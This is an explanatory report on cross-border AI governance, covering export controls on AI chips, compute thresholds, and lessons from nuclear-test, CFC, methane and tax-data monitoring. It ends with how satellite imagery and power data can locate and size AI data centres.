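# Whether computing advances let AI governance reach beyond national borders

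## What it means to govern AI across borders

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and institutions through which societies try to steer how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is national. A government can demand documents from a company on its own territory, send in inspectors and impose fines, but those powers mostly stop at the border. Yet a company may design a model in one country, train it in a second on chips from a factory in a third, and sell access to it almost everywhere.

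A dispute from July 2026 shows how many countries one model can involve. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, of breaking US export controls to build its Kimi K3 model. He said Moonshot had gained access to Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The model's users may live anywhere, and if the allegation is right, its Chinese developer built it using machines in Thailand, with chips designed by an American company and probably made in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

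The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several problems that follow from this spread. A system built in one country can cause harm in another, and firms can move to escape strict rules, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. The United States produced 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 and China 24.2%, so most governments have no leading developer at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that such governments cannot regulate a model at the point of creation. They can influence developers through their markets and through rules on how businesses deploy the finished product. International coordination would help them, but the safety report also lists its drawbacks, including lost sovereignty, fewer regulatory experiments and slow negotiations between states with different goals.

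### Four legal arrangements

Rules for AI that crosses borders come in four legal forms, which differ in who makes the rule and whom it binds.

National law is the most familiar way to govern AI. Executive Order 14110, which the US government issued in October 2023 and later revoked, required companies with very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. Such a law binds a foreign company only if the company sells or operates in the country. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), it does not reach foreign providers that stay out of the market or foreign states that run models on their own machines.

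An extraterritorial rule applies to conduct or companies outside the territory of whoever made it. One such US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Chips in a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia can therefore need a US licence because of who the data centre's customers are. Chinese companies train their models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, as The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reported.

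In supranational regulation, a body above its member states makes and enforces the rules. The European Union is the main example. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains that an EU regulation needs no national implementing law and binds private companies as well as governments. The EU's AI Act is such a regulation. It also covers providers outside the Union whose systems affect people inside it, so it is extraterritorial as well as supranational.

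States consent to be bound by a treaty, and each usually carries out its promises with its own police and courts. Parties to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, for instance, help one another with investigations and electronic evidence. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses the convention as a model for AI, where cross-border law enforcement still lacks standard procedures. Other proposals start with hardware. The researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement", which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites as a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced AI chips.

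### Making a rule and enforcing it abroad

A legislature can write a rule that covers foreigners, but the power to enforce it on foreign soil is separate and much more limited. US officials may decide that a data centre in Thailand needs a licence, but they cannot enter the building, seize the servers or question the staff unless Thailand agrees.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for data centres. Several governments may claim authority over one site: those of the country where it stands, the country where its operator is headquartered, and the countries of the people whose data it stores. But a government with a claim may still be unable to obtain data from the site or restrict its use. Its ability to do so depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

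Governments can get around the problem by acting at home against companies that operate abroad. To estimate how much reach this gives them, Richardson and colleagues collected public information through the third quarter of 2024 on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, and recorded each operator's nationality. US companies operated 18% of the projects but accounted for 48% of the total investment value, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for computing capacity. Operators from the host country accounted for only 11% of the value. These figures suggest that Washington could reach a good deal of foreign computing through US companies, and that a country may not fully control a data centre it pays for on its own soil. The estimate is rough, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value and expect that their figures understate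 China's share.

The accusation against Moonshot depended partly on what the American rules covered at the time. *Caijing* (2026), a Chinese business magazine, noted that US export law then applied to the physical movement of goods. If a Thai or Malaysian data centre had bought its chips lawfully and a Chinese company sent it work over the internet, there was little the United States could punish under existing rules. The exceptions were companies already on a sanctions list, customers who hid their identity behind shell companies, and anyone who smuggled the chips into China. Many Chinese firms had settled on training their models abroad and running them at home. The November rule closed much of this gap on paper by focusing on who benefits from a chip's work instead of where the chip is, though it is much harder for the US government to find out who benefits.

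### Why regulators turn to compute

The philosopher Benjamin Bratton doubts that government by territory can cope with worldwide computing at all. In the FARSIGHT interview *Governing the Megastructure*, he argues that states developed when information, energy and money had a physical footprint that borders could contain, and that worldwide computing has no such footprint. He compares the EU's AI Act to Napoleon passing a law against electricity.

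Models and data move freely across borders, but the machines that run AI occupy physical sites, draw power from a grid and come from a handful of factories. Many proposals for cross-border oversight therefore focus on *compute*, the computing power that trains and runs AI.

A few terms recur in these proposals. A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. A *training run* is the computation that produces a model from data, and its size is the number of FLOP it takes. *Inference* means running the finished model to produce answers or actions. A *compute threshold* is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. US Executive Order 14110 set one at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act set one at 10^25. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) found that in March 2024 only three or four models on the market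 were above the EU threshold and none were above the US threshold.

Suppose that a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and that a developer gets 40% of that speed in practice. A training run would reach 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks with 20,000 such chips, or in nearly five months with 2,000. A threshold in FLOP counts the total operations performed, regardless of how many chips are used or how long they take.

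Other thresholds measure capacity. Park Ji-eun (2026) reported on the Korean news site iNews24 that the American rule of November 2026 applies when a data centre, or several linked ones, supplies a covered company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast the chips work. An inspector can work out capacity by counting chips, but finding out how much of it went into a particular model requires knowing what the chips were doing.

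*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Sastry, Heim and colleagues in February 2024, made the fullest early case for regulating compute. They credit a 2018 work by Tim Hwang with having the idea earlier, but they explain in detail why hardware is easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI. Developers need data, algorithms and compute, they argue, and anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are different in four ways.

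AI chips are detectable, at least in the quantities that matter. Sastry and colleagues describe a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A server with eight of these chips draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A building that uses this much power needs permits, a power connection and a lot of land.

Chips also differ from published algorithms in that they are excludable, so whoever holds one can block everyone else from using it, and in that any computing power one user is occupying is unavailable to others.

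Computing power is also easier to measure than the talent of a research team, for which nobody has a good unit. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed.

Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for more advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuits. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the type that trains most AI. A government with influence over any of these companies also has influence over buyers in every country, which is the main reason compute matters so much for rules that cross borders.

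Sastry and colleagues also argue that it is easier for regulators to watch a model's training than to watch the model once it exists. Training a leading model took tens of thousands of chips, but running one copy of it might take only a few dozen. After training, the model's owner can copy it and thieves can steal it, so a regulator would have to watch many more places across the world. Sastry and colleagues compare watching training with the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that controls the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

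The case has weak points, and *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* concedes several. Some of the paper's contributors worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how governments regulate AI, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion on this score "healthy" in their own summary. The market shares can change. Compute is also only a proxy for danger. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, so a threshold low enough to catch a dangerous specialised model of that size would also catch a great many harmless ones. The compute needed for any given ability also keeps falling. These objections leave a narrower claim, that compute is a workable means of governing the largest models for as long as they remain the most capable.

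### Five steps from a rule to a result

Even a good means of control helps only those who can use it. A regulator has to complete five steps before a rule can change what happens in another country. The American rule on foreign data centres is a convenient test case.

The regulator must *observe* the data centre, which means knowing that it exists and roughly what is in it. It cannot do this if the owner hides the site inside another industrial building, or if the chips went somewhere other than the address on the export papers.

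It must *verify* what the operator declares. If an operator reports that it rents its chips to a local bank, checking this means learning something about what the chips are used for. Customers regard that information as secret, and the operator itself may know little about it.

It must *analyse* the records it has collected on power use, chip shipments and customers to establish whether a particular company went over a particular limit. A customer can frustrate this by splitting the work between several sites or buying through intermediaries. The American rule addresses both tactics by counting linked data centres together and including compute obtained through third parties, but somebody still has to trace the links.

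It must *hold legal authority* over the conduct. Before November 2026, a US official would in most cases have had no rule to apply to a Chinese company renting chips in Johor, the Malaysian state with the fastest-growing cluster of data centres, even with complete proof of the rental.

It must also *enforce*, which means making the company stop or pay. That is hard when the company, its assets and its staff are all in countries that will not help.

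The rule fails if any one step fails. If each of the five steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed together only 59% of the time. Better computing directly affects observing, verifying and analysing. If it made all three perfect, the overall success rate would rise to 81%, the most that better monitoring alone could achieve. That limit is much lower where legal authority or enforcement is much weaker than in this example, as it often is between rival states.

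Computing could also play a part in enforcement. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that a regulator could restrict remotely, though a state would still have to accept such chips on its territory. The four legal arrangements also differ in which stages of governance they handle well. *Beyond Training* finds that a domestic regulator is best at direct enforcement and a body that coordinates many states is best at verification, so the regulator that can impose a fine is often not the one most likely to detect the violation.

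## Whether cheaper information has widened the reach of rules before

An official who does not know who lives in a distant region, or what they own, cannot tax them properly or notice when they break the law. For most of history, finding out meant sending somebody there. Several scholars have concluded that the cost of information helps determine how much territory one authority can govern. If they are right, cheaper monitoring should also extend the reach of AI rules, and earlier cases can help test this idea.

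### From information to territory

The political scientist James Scott gave the best-known historical version of the argument in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Early modern rulers knew little about their own countries. Villages measured land in local units, and many people had no fixed surname. States gradually imposed permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and land registers that tied each plot to a taxpayer. Scott calls the result *legibility*, meaning that an official in the capital could look up what only the neighbours used to know. He also thought legibility could mislead its users, because a register leaves out whatever its designers did not think to record. He partly blames disasters such as Soviet collectivisation on planners who treated simplified records as a complete account of the country.

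The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power in *The Autonomous Power of the State* (1984). *Despotic* power is a ruler's freedom to make decisions without consulting anyone. *Infrastructural* power is the ability to carry out decisions across the whole territory. An ancient emperor could have a courtier killed on a whim but had little control over daily life in a remote province. A modern democracy has no such freedom to kill, yet it deducts tax from almost everyone's wages. Mann attributes the growth of infrastructural power to techniques such as literacy, coinage, standard measures and faster communication. The same techniques can also strengthen merchants, churches and rebels.

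The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the idea to the whole world. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), he defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, and suggests that better surveillance and communication could make one easier to establish. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he considers a future technology that would let small groups cause mass destruction. He argues that near-total surveillance might then be the only way to stop them, though it could also help a tyranny last. He treats policing within countries and cooperation between them as separate problems, because even if every government could watch all its own citizens, governments could still race one another to build something dangerous.

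The economists Alesina and Spolaore (1997), in *On the Number and Size of Nations*, model a related trade-off between the benefits of a large jurisdiction and the difficulty of governing people who want different things. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, give a version with a simple core. People live evenly spread along a line, and each country is a stretch of the line with length S and a government in the middle. The government has a fixed cost, G, so each citizen's share is G/S, which falls as the country grows. But the further citizens are from the middle, the more they lose by living under policies they would not have chosen. The average distance is S/4, so if h is the loss per unit of distance, the average loss is hS/4. The sum of G/S and hS/4 is lowest when S = 2√(G/h).

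Their full formula also includes a term for trade. A large country gives its firms a large home market, but this matters less if they can sell abroad freely, so open trade favours smaller countries.

### A worked illustration

This formula has no separate place for the cost of information. The illustration below adds one, in the spirit of Alesina and Spolaore, but it is not their model and the numbers are invented. Let the cost per person of living under an authority of size s be

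k/s + (a + m)s

where k is the fixed cost that everyone shares, a is the cost of disagreement and m is the cost of monitoring. The first part shrinks as the authority grows and the second part rises. The total is lowest where the two parts are equal, at s = √(k/(a + m)).

With k = 100, a disagreement cost of a = 1 and a monitoring cost of m = 3, the best size is √(100/4) = 5, and each person bears a cost of 40. If monitoring becomes free, the best size doubles to 10 and the cost per person falls to 20. If instead a = 3 and m = 1, the best size also starts at 5, but free monitoring raises it only to about 5.8 and lowers the cost per person to about 35.

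Easier access to information therefore matters a great deal if ignorance kept the authority small, but little if disagreement did. Alesina and colleagues think that disagreement is the more important limit on the size of real countries, and that administrative costs constrain only very large ones.

Two of the illustration's other assumptions may overstate the effect of free monitoring. It keeps k fixed, although computing can also make a small government cheaper to run. If k fell from 100 to 25 while monitoring became free, the best size in the first example would stay at 5. Alesina and colleagues mention this ambiguity in a footnote on technology that lowers the cost of government. The illustration also has costs rise in a straight line with size. If the second part grew with the square of size instead, free monitoring would raise the best size by 59% rather than doubling it. An Independent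 Institute review of Alesina and Spolaore's later book points out that their results can depend heavily on such a choice, since their finding that democracy produces countries that are too small reverses if the cost of being far from the centre rises faster than the distance.

The history of states does not fit the simple argument well either. The number of independent countries rose from 76 in 1946 to 193 in 2002, while telephones, satellites and computers made information far cheaper. Decolonisation and the collapse of the Soviet Union contributed a lot to this increase, and Alesina and colleagues argue that freer trade also made small countries more viable. Cheaper information may have favoured fewer, larger states, but if so, other forces outweighed it.

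Rules about a single activity have a better chance of spreading than states do. A body that regulates only ozone-damaging chemicals does not need its members to agree about religion, language or income tax, so the relevant differences between members can be small even when the countries dislike each other. Alesina and colleagues suggest that global warming might justify making some policy globally. Oversight of AI would be similarly narrow, so other single-purpose systems are a fairer test than the size of countries.

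### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. The organisation preparing for its entry into force runs a worldwide network of stations that detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, where the hard part is working out which signals came from the same event.

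According to *NET-VISA*, a 2013 paper by Arora, Russell and Sudderth, the centre's software processed many thousands of detections a day from roughly 120 seismic stations, and as many as 90% of these detections were false. The software missed nearly a third of the seismic events in the range that mattered, and about half of the events it reported had never happened. A large team of analysts then corrected the results by hand.

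The old software clustered signals that seemed to fit together and then calculated where they had come from. NET-VISA, the replacement that the three researchers built, works in the opposite direction. It takes a hypothetical event, with a place, time, depth and magnitude, and calculates how probable the stations' recordings would be if that event had occurred. It multiplies the answer by how probable such an event was to begin with, and searches for the set of events that scores highest. For events X and recordings Y, this is Bayes' rule:

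P(X | Y) ∝ P(X) × P(Y | X)

One advantage is that the software treats an explosion as less likely if a nearby station should have picked it up but recorded nothing. The older methods ignored stations that had detected nothing. To estimate where events were likely to occur, the researchers based 99.9% of the probability on the locations of past events and spread the remaining 0.1% evenly over the globe, so that the software could still recognise an explosion in a place with no history of earthquakes.

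In a test on a week of data in which analysts had identified 832 events, NET-VISA found 88.5% of them and the old software found 69.7%. The number of missed events fell from about 252 to 96, with no increase in false ones. The improvement was largest for events of magnitude 2 to 3, the weakest in the test, though there were only 36 of these. NET-VISA found 89% of them and the old software 50%. Weak events matter because a state that wanted to cheat would presumably keep its explosions small. NET-VISA also found events that the analysts had missed. A denser network of instruments in the continental United States recorded 132 events during the same week. The analysts' list contained 3% of them, and NET-VISA's contained 14%.

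All of this came from the existing stations and more computing. A week of data took four and a half days to process on a single core, and keeping up with the aftershocks of Japan's 2011 Tohoku earthquake took a machine with 160 cores. The Vienna centre began running the software continuously in June 2012, and Arora later told a conference that it was cutting missed events there by a factor of two to three. This is strong evidence that better analysis can improve treaty monitoring.

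The consequences of detection have changed much less. North Korea, which never signed the treaty, carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The network recorded every test, and the UN Security Council imposed or tightened sanctions after each one, but North Korea kept its weapons. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. Until then, the organisation has no right to send inspectors to a suspected test site.

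The network may well deter secret tests by governments that would be embarrassed to be caught, though it is hard to know how many tests it has prevented. Good remote sensors can also reduce the number of inspections a treaty needs. American and Soviet negotiators disagreed over that number in 1963.

### Tracing a banned gas

Detection had a greater effect in the case of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased it out, and emissions fell for decades before unexpectedly starting to rise in 2013.

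Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, located much of the source using two monitoring stations, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. The stations record a spike when the wind carries polluted air over them. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, the spikes at both stations grew after 2012, while measurements in Europe, North America and Australia were consistent with falling emissions. The researchers explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* that they then used weather data to simulate how plumes of pollution travel, and compared the simulations with the spikes to estimate where the gas had come from.

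They concluded that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase accounted for 40 to 60% of the global rise and came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nature Asia gave the probable cause as new, unreported production. The Conversation (2019) noted that the work also exposed gaps in the world's monitoring network. An illegal factory with no station downwind might have escaped notice for much longer.

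Two stations could identify the region the emissions came from, but not who was responsible. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* acknowledges that they could not even show which industry was. The Environmental Investigation Agency (a campaign group) and the New York Times had already reported, from work on the ground, that Chinese foam makers were using the banned gas, and the Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) reports that by 2019 eastern China's emissions had returned to their pre-2013 level of about 5,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 1,000.

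The atmospheric evidence deserves only part of the credit, because Rigby and colleagues published six years after the rise began, and after the press reports and some of the closures. But the measurements showed that the problem was large, and later that it had gone away, which counting closed factories could not have shown.

Enforcement was also unusually easy. China belonged to the treaty, the factories were already illegal, and the Chinese government had the power to close them and little reason to protect them. A foreign inspector could not have closed them. If the government had been making the gas for a purpose it considered vital, the same measurements might have led only to a diplomatic dispute.

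### Methane alerts

Large methane leaks are much more common, and the UN now detects many of them. In 2022 the UN Environment Programme launched the Methane Alert and Response System, which uses satellite data to find very large leaks, mainly from oil and gas sites, and notifies the governments and companies responsible.

UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) reports that the UN's methane detection programme combines data from more than 30 satellite instruments and uses AI to tell methane from background noise, which lets its analysts process 12 to 15 times more data. The AI picks out 80 to 85% of the leaks that analysts go on to confirm, and a person still checks each one before the programme sends an alert.

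Responses have not kept pace with the alerts. Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks* reports that the share of alerts that received a response rose from 1% to 12% in the year to October 2025. By the following July it had reached only 13%, according to UN News' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026). The programme's target is for countries to respond to 80% by 2030. Ten countries already do, so a government that makes the effort can meet the target.

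New Energy World explains that a response means investigating the cause of a leak and sharing the findings, including whether the operator has done anything about it, so a response does not always mean a repair. By June 2026 the system had issued more than 5,000 alerts, according to Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026). In November the programme announced that governments and companies had dealt with 46 large sources, according to EcoPortal's *El PNUMA anuncia en la COP31 el bloqueo de 46 grandes fuentes* (2026). The two figures do not give a repair rate, because one source can trigger many alerts, but the difference is still very large.

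Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026) put the climate benefit of the repairs that did happen at the equivalent of taking 26 million cars off the road for a year. A few enormous leaks can matter more than thousands of small ones. But Bloomberg's *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings* (2025) noted that atmospheric data showed little effect so far on the world's total methane emissions.

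Some governments don't answer the UN's alerts because they lack the technical means to investigate, and others because they have different priorities. Unlike the Chinese foam makers, an operator with a leaking well may not be breaking any law, and no treaty obliges a government to answer, so the system relies on persuasion. The International Energy Agency's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* points out that a country can sell the gas it stops wasting, but that incentive is evidently not always enough. Martin Krause, who directs the UN programme's climate division, said that "the challenge is no longer finding emissions but acting on them".

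### Exchanging bank data

The largest change in behaviour came from governments sharing bank account data, which requires no satellites or sensors. For decades, wealthy people could hide money from their tax authority by keeping it in a foreign bank. After the financial crisis of 2008, the G20 group of large economies made tax havens sign agreements to hand over account data on request. These agreements had limited effects. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, explain that a tax authority had to suspect somebody before it could ask for data, and without the data it had little basis for suspicion. Evaders could also use havens that had no agreement with their home country.

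The United States was more forceful. Its Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 required foreign financial institutions to report their American customers or face a withholding tax, and almost all agreed to report. In 2014 other governments followed with the Common Reporting Standard, under which banks identify foreign residents' accounts and report the balances and income to their own tax authority every year. That authority sends the data to the customer's home country without waiting for a request. In 2024 governments exchanged information on 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025).

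Boas and colleagues measured the effect in Denmark, which receives about 650,000 of these reports a year. They matched the reports to tax returns, wealth records and international bank transfers for the whole Danish population. To find out how much hidden money returned to Denmark, they compared people's transfers from their own foreign accounts with payments from other people, before and after governments announced the new system. They also arranged random audits of taxpayers whose returns did not match the banks' reports.

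The researchers estimate that about 40% of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden returned to Denmark. Most of it belonged to the richest 0.1% of households. Taxpayers began to declare another 20% themselves. A further 10% remained undeclared but had become visible to auditors, who could pursue it. Together these make up the study's headline result, a 70% reduction in the offshore tax gap, although Denmark had not yet taxed the last 10%.

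*Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) estimates that around 7% of the world's household financial wealth was held offshore in 2023, much the same share as in 2001. But the amount invisible to tax authorities fell.

*The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, from the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation, cautioned that developing countries might benefit less than Denmark, which has a capable tax authority. The researchers now cite newer studies of France, South Africa and Colombia, all of which point to large improvements.

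Computers made it practical to match so many records, but banks and tax offices had already processed domestic records this way for years. What they had lacked was an agreement to send the data abroad. The exchange then worked because the data went to authorities with the power and a reason to act on it. A Danish tax officer has authority over Danish residents wherever they keep their money, and the Danish government collects the tax. By contrast, a methane alert may reach a ministry with no inspectors, and no authority has the power over North Korea that a tax office has over a taxpayer. American pressure also mattered, as Washington used access to its financial system to obtain records from banks abroad, much as its 2026 rule on data centres uses access to American chips.

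More computing will not necessarily close the rest of the gap. Some of the banks' reports contain errors, taxpayers enter foreign income in the wrong box, and the correct tax rate can depend on the country the income came from. Boas and colleagues found that these problems limited how far the Danish authority could automate corrections, so somebody still has to examine individual cases.

A harder problem is that the exchange depends on the honesty of banks that the receiving country cannot inspect. Boas and colleagues looked at Danes who had moved money to or from their own foreign accounts. The foreign banks should have reported these accounts, but in close to 30% of cases no report had arrived. Denmark cannot easily audit or fine a bank in Singapore, and Singapore's authorities have no tax revenue of their own at stake. The OECD's reviews show a similar gap between law and practice. Of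 118 jurisdictions, 97% had largely adequate laws, but only 63% of the 108 whose practice had been examined were on track.

Evaders have also found several ways around the standard, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026), which reviews ten years of its use. About 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British property, which banks do not have to report. Shell companies also hide owners. Tax authorities could match 82 to 96% of the accounts that individuals held directly, but in Denmark and Great Britain they could identify the true owners of only 60% of the passive companies whose owners the rules cover. Leaked records from a bank on the Isle of Man showed that the rules let it pass responsibility for 81% of the relevant wealth to smaller firms, some of which the customers controlled.

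Coverage is uneven as well. A country usually can't receive data unless it can also send it, which excludes many poorer countries. Godar and Vergara estimate that no automatic exchange covers 37% of the offshore wealth held by sub-Saharan Africans, or 48% of that held by people in the Middle East and North Africa. The United States, the world's largest financial centre, was powerful enough to start such a system and to exempt itself from part of it. It has never joined the common standard. It receives detailed reports on its own taxpayers but sends back much less, and its banks do not have to report the people behind company accounts.

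The havens are the clearest test of whether the data or the enforcement changed behaviour, because all the participating ones signed up to the same standard. Parrinello cites a 2023 study by Annette Alstadsæter and colleagues that compared them. The researchers found that the money owners brought home rose by up to 73% where havens enforced the standard strictly, but found no response where enforcement was weak.

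## Finding AI data centres from outside a country

A government that wants to apply a rule to a foreign data centre must first know that the data centre exists. It can learn a lot without anyone's permission by using what arms-control negotiators call *national technical means*, a state's own ways of observing another from outside, such as satellites. These methods suit AI because a large data centre needs a great deal of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat that the operator must remove from the building.

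A cluster of 100,000 chips needs 168 megawatts if each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server that holds it, and cooling and other equipment add 20%. That is about a fifth of the electricity used by San Diego, which averages about 800 megawatts according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), so the site would be conspicuous. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs less than 2 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary commercial building.

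### What satellite images show

Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a public database of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* explains that analysts usually first learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or social media posts, and then look for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there by their similarity to an Amazon site in Indiana.

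From above, a data centre can resemble a warehouse or factory, so analysts tell them apart by the equipment outside: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators along the walls, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 metres wide, fine enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, and a recent image can cost several thousand dollars.

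Satellite images are most reliable as a record of construction. On 21 April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new data centre in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses pictures of the site to show that the foundations were unfinished on 3 April and that the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the slower progress in the pictures fits the change in its own schedule. It had originally promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and by that April it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026.

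According to the Federation of American Scientists study, finding data centres without a tip is less certain to work, because many of the buildings look generic. Clouds can also block the view for long periods in rainy regions. Once a site is finished, little changes on the outside except the cars in the car park.

### Estimating capacity from cooling equipment

The roof hides the chips, so Epoch AI estimates a site's computing capacity from the machines outside. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, then gives the amount of heat each unit can remove. From this they calculate

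IT power = (heat removed per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

*IT power* is the electricity available to the computing equipment. Dividing by the overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system also removes. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and used the model to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute for the towers, equivalent to about 212 megawatts by standard conversions.

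Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its model's estimates were almost exactly right in both. Where it had other evidence to compare, such as a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the expected figure. These comparisons are a weaker test because the researchers had tuned the model using the same reference data. Product specifications suggest that a cooling system's true capacity could be half or twice the estimate. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimates 100 megawatts, the true value should usually be between 71 and 140 megawatts.

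Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though each can house tens of thousands of chips.

To estimate the number of chips from a building's power, the analysts work out which chips the owner was buying shortly before the building opened. If a building has 100 megawatts of IT power, each chip draws 1 kilowatt, and servers and networking multiply that by 1.74, the building can power about 57,000 chips. Errors in the power estimate and in the guess about the chip both affect this number. Epoch AI then converts it to *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance.

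Analysts can narrow their estimate of a data centre's power by comparing independent sources. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures for total power from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the analysts settled on 147.

In November 2026 Epoch AI ranked the site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest data centre it tracks, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which had led in September, was second with about 946 megawatts, and Abilene was third with about 824. Given the margin of error, the true order could be different. The figures measure capacity, which sites do not always fully use.

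Epoch AI's database had over a dozen sites when it opened in November 2025. A year later it covered 96 sites and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 46% of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be between 30% and 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will eventually have at least 100 megawatts. Most of the sites it tracks are in the United States.

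### Heat and electricity

Thermal images can help show whether a finished site is running. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for buildings that stay in a narrow temperature range all day, because their chips run constantly and need constant cooling. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared images as particularly promising for finding concealed data centres.

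Little public evidence yet shows how well thermal imaging from space can find data centres. The Federation of American Scientists study leaves thermal images to future research, though it predicts that HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, will show useful detail at 3.5-metre resolution. Epoch AI already uses some thermal video from drones, but a government can keep drones out of its airspace.

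Ordinary satellite images also sometimes contain clues that a data centre is operating. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears. In August 2026 Epoch AI used these smears to conclude that a building at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was operating.

Electricity supply gives a rough idea of a site's size. At the first Colossus data centre in Memphis, the local utility said that a new substation would supply 150 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists study inferred from pictures that another substation of similar size would supply about as much, and the utility's plans confirmed this. The study also reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 in April 2025. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones.

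Utility records can show how much power a customer uses. A data centre's demand stays high and steady day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that a steady load of 10 megawatts is visible to a utility but does not identify an AI site. The method also requires the utility's cooperation or espionage, and it misses sites that generate their own power.

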